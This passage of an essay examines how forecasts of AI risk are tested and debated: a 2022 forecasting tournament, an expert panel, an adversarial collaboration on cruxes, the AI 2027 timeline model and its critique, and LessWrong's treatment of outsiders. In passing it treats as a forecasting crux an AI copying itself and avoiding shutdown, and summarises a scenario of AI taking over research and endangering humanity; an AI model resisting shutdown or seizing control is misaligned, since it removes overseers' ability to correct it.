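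A forecast's Brier score doesn't depend on who made the forecast or how they phrased it. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave language models 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The best models appeared to score better than the human crowd but scored significantly worse than a group of experts. Even though a model has no reputation to lose, readers can use its scores on hundreds of questions to judge how far to trust its next forecast.

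A credence in human extinction by 2100 also has a date, but most people who state one would be dead by then anyway. Human survival would also be only weak evidence about whose credence was better. Suppose one person says 25%, another says 0.1%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 75% chance and the second 99.9%, so the outcome favors the second by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Researchers have therefore tried indirect tests, looking at whether people who forecast well in the short run agree about the long run, and whether any nearer event would change people's minds.

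### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test forecasts, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts about events up to about two years away. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for 2100:

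| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had to absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also blamed the format. One recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and waits of more than a week for feedback.

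Another commenter there pointed to a survey of the public that the institute had also run. People who answered in odds, such as 1 in 50,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the gap but expected a smaller one among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had settled views. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter when the dispute is between 0.38% and 3%.

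The institute could not wait to see whether forecasts for dates after 2030 came true, so it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method it calls reciprocal scoring. Those who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the five domain experts in the top fifth of their group, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole.

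Nobody knows yet whether reciprocal scoring predicts accuracy in the long run. Superforecasters did better at it only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Their higher scores could therefore reflect belonging to that group as much as good judgment.

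### Who turned out to be accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities the two groups gave to results that AI later achieved. The first three rows are standard tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

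| Result reached by AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% scored 0.95 on the Brier scale and a forecast of 8.6% scored 0.84, while 50% would have scored 0.25. One surprise does not show that anyone was badly calibrated, because events given 8.6% should happen about one time in twelve. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor calibration, but they are not independent, because whatever sped up progress on one test probably sped it up on the others.

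The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on AI but further off on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. They may therefore have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect fast change in general, and AI did change fast.

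Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of many participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule.

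Accuracy was not significantly correlated with estimates of long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. A good record on other questions shows skill with credences, but the tournament gives no reason to think that this skill extends to extinction, so the record lends little support to a forecaster's p(doom), whether it is 0.1% or 25%. Thirty-eight questions, many of them unrelated to AI, could easily miss a modest correlation. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030.

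One commenter on the tournament's announcement named several forecasters with strong records whose estimates of AI risk are higher than the average superforecaster's. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that someone who shares those estimates is more likely to notice such cases.

The tournament also provides weak evidence that members of the rationalist community and neighboring communities are not much more careful than other people. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. The evidence is weak because the institute chose superforecasters for their accuracy and experts for their knowledge, and because meetup attendance is a rough measure of membership.

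All of these people had also agreed to months of forecasting with deadlines and rewards, which authors who add a percentage to a post usually don't have. The results show how accurate credences can be when people work on them, so the credences in ordinary forum posts are probably less accurate.

### The expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters in waves. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a single median.

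In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are close, whereas the two groups' extinction probabilities in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that people can agree about when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about how dangerous it will be.

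These forecasts may again be too slow. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute judges from recent benchmark results that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Experts in the 2022 tournament made the same mistake. The institute repeats some questions, so panelists have more opportunity to correct it, and readers can see whether the answers change. In the ninth wave, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asks about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, and also about outcomes that will soon be known, such as losses from cybercrime.

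The institute also misreported one of the panel's numbers as a credence. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who was certain of moderate progress could still expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report after critics on the EA Forum noticed the mistake, according to an update to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The critics could find it because the report printed the question, which people who state a p(doom) often leave out.

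### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The 2022 tournament left open whether people would have changed their views if they had spent longer on AI alone and looked for the source of their disagreement. The institute tried this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result. The participants did not follow CFAR's double crux procedure step by step, but they had the same aim.

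Eleven of the 22 participants were skeptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" experts, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls in which a member of each group summarized the other's view before the two looked for cruxes.

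Participants and researchers thought of about 250 candidate questions, most of which would be settled by 2030. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions meant to take about ten minutes each to forecast and four meant to take about an hour each.

The participants hardly converged. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Lohn later reinterpreted the starting figures. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to the then-new GPT-4 rather than to the arguments they had heard.

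To test a candidate crux, the researchers asked each person how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. They then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen. In their example, Alice thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and that a catastrophe would then be 28% likely. If AI does not do this by 2030, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20.

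These are the median answers for five of the candidates. The researchers took each median separately, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
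| Respected alignment researchers, who work on making AI safe, change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction advance | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

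The event in the first row was the best crux for bringing the two sides together. One typical pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning whether the event had happened would on average narrow the gap to 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%. In the invented dispute over school uniforms, one crux closed the whole gap.

This is partly because a person's current credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. A large surprise was still possible for the skeptics, but they could not have thought it likely. Rosenberg and colleagues add that events before 2030 can provide only limited evidence about 2100, and that the study may have missed better questions.

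The table also shows that people can discuss a topic constantly without treating it as a crux. Faster economic growth, a rule that companies must test AI systems before release, and AI risk becoming a more partisan issue all made no difference to the median person in either group. Other events would change minds but almost certainly won't happen. Skeptics would put the risk at 1.3% after two AI incidents with large and growing death tolls, but they gave such incidents only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030. A skeptic could therefore honestly name them as a crux without ever expecting to reconsider.

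An author who writes "my crux is X" could therefore support the claim with three probabilities: that X is true, that the conclusion holds if X is true, and that it holds if X is false. The author could still make these numbers up, but they would have to be consistent with the author's overall credence in the conclusion.

For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because a trusted peer's change of mind would suggest that new evidence had appeared, but they could not rule out deference. Either way, such a crux is of little use to an outside critic, because it identifies whose opinion matters but not which argument to answer.

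The search for cruxes was better at showing where the two groups disagreed. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, meaning extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

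These dates reflected the skeptics' expectation of slow change and their distrust of long theoretical arguments. The concerned group trusted such arguments more, and thought of the large mammals that died out after humans reached most continents. How far to trust such arguments may be one of the deepest cruxes between the groups, but no event before 2030 will settle it, so a search for dated events was unlikely to reveal it.

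The researchers judged that, by the end, each side could summarize the other's best arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, though some still felt misunderstood.

The project is therefore strong evidence against expecting cruxes to produce agreement about AI risk, at least among people chosen because they disagreed so much. It is only weak evidence against naming cruxes, because no comparison group spent the same hours in ordinary debate. Without one, it is unclear whether looking for cruxes helped people understand each other or kept them from moving further. Opponents in other fields also tend to keep their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked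 with a rival said their beliefs had changed somewhat, 24% said they hadn't, and about 41% said it was complicated. Many of these scholars gained a more precise idea of when each theory holds, and the concerned and skeptical groups gained something similar.

### The AI 2027 model

A forecast can also be checked before its date arrives if its author publishes the reasoning. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI systems take over AI research, improve very quickly and put humanity in danger. The group also released a computer model of when AI would be able to do the work of the best programmers. Anyone could run the model and change its assumptions to see how the forecast changed, which a single stated credence doesn't allow.

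titotal (2025) did so in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, posted about eleven weeks later. The critique argues that the formal apparatus gave weak assumptions an authority they had not earned. titotal is a computational physicist who claimed no expertise in AI, worked on the critique in spare time and could not promise that it was free of errors. titotal stated all this at the start in ordinary sentences, which give a reader as much to go on as a good epistemic status header. The program ran to only about 300 lines, so someone used to modeling could follow it without being an AI researcher.

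Much of the critique concerned the assumed shape of progress. The model used a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. It tracks the length of tasks that a system completes 50% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. If this length doubles at regular intervals, growth is exponential. The forecasters also gave weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

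An example with invented figures shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, and we want to predict when AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours.

| Task length at the start | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 44 months | 32 months |
| One minute | 80 months | 45 months |

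If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the task length becomes infinite after five years from any starting point, because 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 and so on adds up to 60 months. The forecast then depends much less on what AI can do today than on the assumed curve. A simulation can produce a smooth range of dates by varying the other inputs thousands of times. Readers may think this range comes from data, when it is largely determined by a judgment about the curve.

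Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had checked titotal's article for errors and had released an updated model on June 8, eleven days before titotal posted. titotal acknowledged that the forecasters had been open and helpful and that the update dealt with some objections, but thought that most still stood. The forecasters argued that even a flawed model was worth publishing because it showed where their dates came from and gave others something to criticize and improve. A critic on the EA Forum answered that a bad model can be worse than none, and cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's.

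*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a long reply, defended the model in part. It thanked titotal for the substance but argued that the critique sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. It also objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title. In the comments on the reply, someone who had helped shape *AI 2027*, and who admitted to being biased, praised it as a work that tried to be persuasive only if its claims were true, but did not think the same of titotal's critique. The objection to the title is about style and has no bearing on whether the curve was justified. The critique gained 286 points on the EA Forum despite its blunt title, but titotal was already known there, so this doesn't show how a stranger would have fared.

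Later data do not settle the dispute either. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Progress sped up, as the forecasters had expected. That does not justify the particular curve they chose or show that they had good reason to choose it in 2025, because even a weak model can predict the right direction.

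Defenders of explicit reasoning can point out that titotal found the faults only because the forecasters had published their code. If they had written only "we expect this in 2027", critics could have called the date implausible but could not have shown which assumption produced it. The forecasters also changed the model, which they would have had little reason to do if they had published it as a formality to avoid blame.

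Critics of the style can point out that for eleven weeks readers met the model as support for a widely read story, and that few of them were able to check it. In *The practical value of flawed models*, one reader describes running the code and distrusting the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero. That reader still missed how strange the curve was, along with several other problems that titotal found. For anyone who did not run the code, the model worked much like the manager's econometric analysis, as a sign that somebody had done the calculations.

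Both sides are right about this case. Publication helped the few readers who could check the model, but it also impressed many who could not, and it helped them only after someone who could had spent a great deal of unpaid time on it. The AI Futures Project has since helped make checking easier in one respect, because scoring forecasts for a single year takes far less skill than finding a fault in a growth curve. With AI Digest and Epoch AI, it analyzed a survey of forecasts about AI progress in 2025 and published the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

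One dispute cannot show how often published models contain faults like these, or how often anyone finds them. *AI 2027* was unusually famous, which made it worth a physicist's time. A model with the same faults behind an obscure post would probably have gone unexamined. To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose a sample of models before knowing whether they contained errors, and examine each as closely as titotal examined this one.

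## Fieldwork and admission rules: how outsiders' arguments fare

titotal's critique of *AI 2027* did well on the EA Forum, but titotal was no stranger there. A stranger's post usually differs from a member's in several ways at once, so a cool reception can have several causes.

Suppose an economist new to LessWrong argues that investors do not expect AI to transform the economy soon, because interest rates would be higher if they did. The post gets few points. Readers may have marked it down for its style, since it has no header, credence or crux. They may also have rejected its conclusion, distrusted an unknown author, or stopped reading because the economics was unfamiliar. The outsider discount is only the penalty for style. The other reactions can also be unfair, but the economist could not prevent them by learning to write headers.

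### Fieldwork in the community

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on AI ethics and on technology in China, and four colleagues studied the people who work on AI safety. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), they argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. The groups include effective altruists, people who study threats to human survival, and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future.

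Ahmed and colleagues analyze four activities, according to Princeton's center CITP, which hosted a talk on the work: community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They think each one both produces claims about AI and holds the community together. Their paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the recommended books and forums, takes a job at a tech company and keeps up with research posted on the same forums. By the time such a student has something to contribute, they have spent years reading work written in the community's style.

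In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says the team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They noticed that many people in the field had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, and some philosophy. Starting from one donor is a practical way to find a community, but it tends to find people already connected by money and friendship. A safety researcher with a government grant and no interest in effective altruism would be easy to miss.

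Ahmed describes forum research as fast and not peer reviewed. In her account, people post unfinished work and build on one another's because they feel the problem is urgent. She also says the community has set up its own think tanks and polling organizations, whose figures then reach journalists and policymakers. Ahmed is a critic of the field, and she says in the interview that many researchers regard some of its work as pseudoscience.

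Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reads the study as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust, reputation and shared jargon. Under those conditions, members could easily discount an argument because it came from an outsider. However, the study did not compare how members received equally good arguments from insiders and outsiders, so it cannot show that they do this.

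A LessWrong member shared the paper's abstract and introduction, and the post drew three comments. One reader struggled with the large blocks of prose and could not find the main point. Another suggested changing the formatting of shared papers, and the member who had posted it apologized for the confusion. Nobody discussed whether the paper described the community accurately.

The complaint about the prose may well have been fair, and a member's post with the same faults might have drawn the same reply. The three comments also don't show what silent readers thought. Still, the exchange shows how readers who have trouble with the presentation of an outsider's argument can discuss that instead, neither answering the argument nor rejecting it.

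### Two systems of publication

Many AI safety researchers rarely need to persuade outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field with its own training programs, funders and places to publish. This criticism comes from inside the same network. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also given the field more than $205 million since January 2024.

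David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 about why researchers outside universities avoid academic venues. They tend to tell him that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they do not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are too busy and nobody wants to write them. The second reason is a matter of style, and here the safety researchers are the outsiders. An academic who has never written an epistemic status header has the same difficulty, but learning to write a conference paper takes much longer.

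If a group assumes that everyone worth talking to is already a colleague, outsiders' arguments tend to go unread rather than lose credibility. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text, complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ignore mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. If that is right, the newcomers missed useful knowledge without ever having evaluated it.

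AI safety researchers have practical reasons to stay within their own circle. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a research team, found it much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Even a stranger who wrote perfectly in the community's style would have needed vetting.

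Closeness may also help new ideas survive their awkward early stages. aog argues in *aog's Shortform* that small intellectual scenes are good at producing novel work because members share a framework in which an odd idea makes sense. aog sees several scenes within AI risk, including one united by a high p(doom) and a wish to stop or pause AI development, and another united by technical work on present-day systems. If so, an argument that marks someone as an outsider in one part of the community may be ordinary in another. A defender of tight scenes can also grant that their members are bad at noticing mistakes they share.

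### What the gatekeepers ask for

The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong for technical work, has an explicit admission rule. According to Transformer, a new member must gain "significant trust" from existing members, and one way to earn it is to post a lot of excellent work on alignment to LessWrong. The moderators say working on alignment professionally is not enough.

The rule gives little weight to credentials, which helps talented amateurs and hurts professors who expect their titles to count. It does not mention headers, credences or cruxes, but applicants have to impress people on LessWrong, so any preference those readers have for the house style would affect the decision. A professor rejected by the forum could not tell whether the reason was the style, the quality of the work or a lack of friends there.

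In one case, an endorsement seems to have changed the outcome. A moderator in a thread on *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* recalls rejecting a comment submitted by an AI agent. The agent replied that Janus, the pseudonymous LessWrong member who ran it, could vouch for it. Janus did, and the moderator eventually approved the comment. If the text had not changed in the meantime, its style and content cannot explain why it was approved. The moderator remarks that people they respect often take up ideas that sound crazy to anyone who hasn't followed the arguments, but that investigating every such idea in depth is not obviously worthwhile.

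### Why a filter on style can help

Moderators have limited time, and interest in AI safety has grown very quickly. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Readers also filter posts themselves. One EA Forum user found the front page full of generic posts, presumably by first-time authors. That user rarely opens anything with fewer than 15 points, although such posts made up more than half the page, so a good first post would have to reach 15 points without that user's vote.

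A hypothetical example shows what a filter on style can and cannot do. Suppose 200 posts arrive in a month, 20 of them are good, and the moderators have time to read only 40 carefully. They could choose 40 at random, or they could skim all 200 and drop the ones that sound wrong. Ten of the good posts are in the house style and ten are in other styles. If the moderators skim, they keep nine of the first group, four of the second, and 27 of the 180 bad posts, which leaves 40 to read.

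In a third version, careless authors use language models to imitate the house style, so 117 bad posts pass the skim instead of 27. The moderators have 130 posts left and read 40 at random.

| | Random choice | Style filter | Style filter after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts left after the skim | No skim | 40 | 130 |
| Good posts found in the house style (of 10) | 2 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Good posts found in other styles (of 10) | 2 | 4 | 1.2 |
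| All good posts found | 4 | 13 | 4 |

Before anyone imitates the house style, the filter more than triples the number of good posts that moderators find. It favors the house style, but good authors in other styles also do better than they would in a lottery, because moderators waste less time on bad posts. However, if the skim let through only one of those authors' ten good posts, they would do better in a lottery.

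Once machines imitate the signs the filter relies on, it finds no more good posts than a lottery would. It also remains unfair, finding more than twice as many good posts in the house style as in other styles. Moderators may not notice, because they never read the posts they dropped. They have a reason to look for a sign that machines cannot easily produce, such as a trusted member's recommendation, but strangers are the least likely to have one.

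*Alignment Against Itself*, the Continuity Project's critique of LessWrong's policy on machine-written text, quotes the policy's main terms. Established users may use AI if they spend at least one minute editing every 50 words, add significant value to the output and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. First-time authors may not use any AI text in their submissions. The policy makes an exception for autonomous AI agents, but according to the critique, hardly any existing agent meets its conditions.

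The editing rule requires 40 minutes of work on a 2,000-word post. That takes real effort, as Spence's theory requires, but readers cannot see whether the author did the work. The rule against sounding like an AI assistant is easier to enforce because moderators can apply it to the text alone. It could also penalize people for their style if they happen to write bland, tidy prose, though for resembling a machine rather than for lacking the community's markers.

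The stricter rule for newcomers is reasonable, because a regular who breaks the rules has a reputation to lose. But a newcomer who writes English as a second language may have to give up help that a fluent regular can still use.

### Authors who felt shut out

Andy Williams, of the Nobeah Foundation in Nairobi, makes the most general complaint about style in *Expanding AI and AI Alignment Discourse*. He praises the alignment community for its structured reasoning and probabilistic thinking, but argues that its norms have begun to determine which ideas are heard at all. He says members may judge an idea by "aesthetic markers" of good thinking, such as writing style, before checking its logic. He calls the result an illusion of rigor, in which people respond to how an author presents an idea, treat agreement with accepted frameworks as verification, and give more attention to well-known thinkers.

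Williams proposes that researchers test unusual proposals through adversarial collaboration, bring in other disciplines, and use citation patterns to find places where the field has become too narrow. The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk took the median skeptic 80 hours, so moderators could hardly offer one to every author. Williams explains how a penalty for style might work but has no data on whether one exists. The paper does not identify a sound argument that the community rejected for its style, or compare accepted and rejected posts.

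Williams (2025) offers some evidence in *Epistemic Closure and the Irreversibility of Misalignment*, in which an AI system analyzed how people had rejected or failed to engage with his own framework for "decentralized collective intelligence". He concludes that cognitive, institutional, social and infrastructural filters together prevented evaluators from recognizing the framework.

Readers also ignore proposals that are weak or hard to follow, so Williams's experience does not favor one explanation over the other. He adds that the paper's acceptance supports his thesis. If both rejection and acceptance count in favor of a theory, it fails Yudkowsky's test that a belief must rule out some experience. A better test would compare Williams's framework with proposals that differ mainly in style and that judges who don't know him rate as similar in quality.

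*Language is not a compression algorithm for anxiety*, a LessWrong post by someone who had made an earlier submission, makes similar complaints about the forum. It asks readers to consider whether an idea is coherent instead of who proposed it, and to write structured rebuttals in place of "silent rejections". The author fears that the forum rewards writing that insiders find easy to read. Yet one of the proposed remedies is more labeling, with a tag that distinguishes a polished theory from a rough idea, which is close to what Raemon suggested in 2018.

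Other authors may hold back arguments before anyone can reject them. In *alephwyr's Shortform*, alephwyr criticizes a cluster of common rationalist premises about alignment but declines to list every weakness, partly because readers might not trust the list "given my lack of authority". alephwyr does not mention style as a reason for distrust.

Complaints like these can make discounting look more common than it is, because people who write bad posts have every reason to blame the forum's style. But others leave without complaining, so discounting could also be more common than the complaints indicate.

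### Critics who got a hearing

The community pays for a lot of disagreement, which suggests that it does not simply shut it out. Effective altruists ran a contest for criticism of their movement in 2022, and Open Philanthropy ran one in 2023 for essays that might change its views on AI. Both offered five-figure prizes. The EA Forum also has separate tags for criticism of effective altruism and for criticism of its culture.

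*AGI and the EMH*, by Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, argued that real interest rates should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or human extinction, because both would give people less reason to save. Rates were low, so investors apparently expected neither soon. The essay won one of the top prizes in Open Philanthropy's contest, so at least in that contest, an argument that drew on economics and challenged forecasts of powerful AI arriving soon could win.

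The prizes are good evidence that the community does not generally refuse to hear unwelcome conclusions. They are weaker evidence about style, because entrants know who the judges are and can write for them, so even a sincere request for criticism can teach critics to write like members. Judges, unlike forum readers, also have a duty to read what is submitted. Ahmed and colleagues would add that prize competitions help sustain the community by drawing new people into its debates.

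Hostile posts also appear on the forums outside contests. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions* tells EA Forum readers that a "rot" in their community should discourage them from trusting its members, its leaders, the forum or LessWrong. It questions the community's views on topics such as experience and peer review. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reached the forum because a member liked it and posted a copy. Critics who already know the forum still have an advantage over the civil servant who does not.

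### Outsiders have house styles too

Academics, economists and companies also judge arguments by their form. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who warn of AI catastrophe to set out a formal model and publish it in peer-reviewed journals, as climate scientists had done. The demand is partly reasonable, because a model lets critics find the assumption they reject, as titotal did with *AI 2027*. But an argument in ordinary prose can be sound without a formal model, and a reader who dismisses it only because it has not appeared in a journal is judging it by its form.

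Peer review can also become a formality. Transformer describes overworked computer scientists who hand their reviewing to ChatGPT, a practice common enough that a leading machine learning conference added a statement condemning it. Trusting every published paper because experts have supposedly checked it would be the same mistake as trusting every epistemic status header.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for critics to answer. A reader on the EA Forum accused them in turn of accepting only empirical evidence, and linked to an entry on "logical rudeness", a LessWrong term for bad conduct in argument. Both sides are disputing what form an argument should take, but a change of style would not resolve the dispute because they also disagree about substance. People who expect no direct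 evidence before a catastrophe have to rely on theory, and can offer nothing else to people who distrust it.

Academics sometimes judge LessWrong by its general reputation. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to the feeling that someone is trying to recruit you to their religion. Krueger warned forum members that unsupported claims on the site lead some established researchers to conclude that people there know little and are very sure of themselves. Those researchers then take careful posts on the site less seriously too.

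Arguments are also sometimes discounted because of their conclusions. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If this is accurate, two papers with the same format and employer could be held to different standards because of their conclusions. This is one person's account of a company's internal review, and standards on a forum may be quite different.

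Navaie proposes that alignment researchers publish their data, methods and conflicts of interest, and expects this to help outsiders scrutinize claims and contribute. It should help outsiders who read the research, but those who write their own might find these requirements harder to meet than a request for an epistemic status header, because a laboratory can pay staff to prepare data and arrange a replication, while someone writing in their spare time cannot.

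LessWrong's standard may therefore be easier for many people to meet. Someone without a doctorate or an employer in the field can post there and get a reply the same day, whereas the institutions where the economist and the civil servant work would never consider the arguments of most forum members. Penalizing people for their style on LessWrong matters most in fields where the forum has unusual influence, such as AI safety.

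### Learning the local language

People who stay in an online community tend to pick up its language, which makes a penalty for style harder to detect. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied this in *No Country for Old Members* (2013), using years of posts from two beer-review websites. They built a statistical model of each site's language for each month, then used it to score how unusual the language of each new review was for that month.

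New members' language at first differed from the community's, then grew closer to it until they stopped adapting. The community's language kept changing, so long-standing members gradually began to sound old-fashioned. How a member's language changed early on also helped predict how long they would stay.

People can adopt a community's language without any pressure to agree on a doctrine, as beer reviewers did. The same process on LessWrong would make headers and cruxes common even if readers never penalized writers for leaving them out. A critic who points out that most popular posts are in the house style therefore has not shown that the style made them popular. Their authors may have been on the site longest and learned both the subject and the vocabulary.

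The method could help separate these explanations. A researcher could measure how much the language of each first post on LessWrong differed from the site's language that month, and compare that difference with the points the post received. Judges would rate the quality of each argument after reading it in plain words, and the researcher would compare only posts with similar ratings, similar conclusions and authors with no previous connection to the site. Subject matter could still distort the results, since an economist's first post contains unusual words partly because it is about economics. The researcher could reduce this problem by measuring only words that do not depend on the subject, such as "crux", "credence" and "update".

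Even then, authors who write in the house style on their first day may differ in other ways, such as having read the site for years. An experiment that varied only the wording of an argument would avoid that problem. The existing evidence can sometimes isolate the effect of an endorsement, as with the AI agent's comment, and it shows that unwelcome conclusions can win prizes, but it does not isolate the effect of style.

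## Audits and trials: keeping a standard from becoming a formality

Psychology, surgery and intelligence analysis all have standards for careful work, and researchers have measured whether people in each field meet them. The data from these fields on people complying in form only are much better than anything available for LessWrong.

### Plans that nobody compared with the paper

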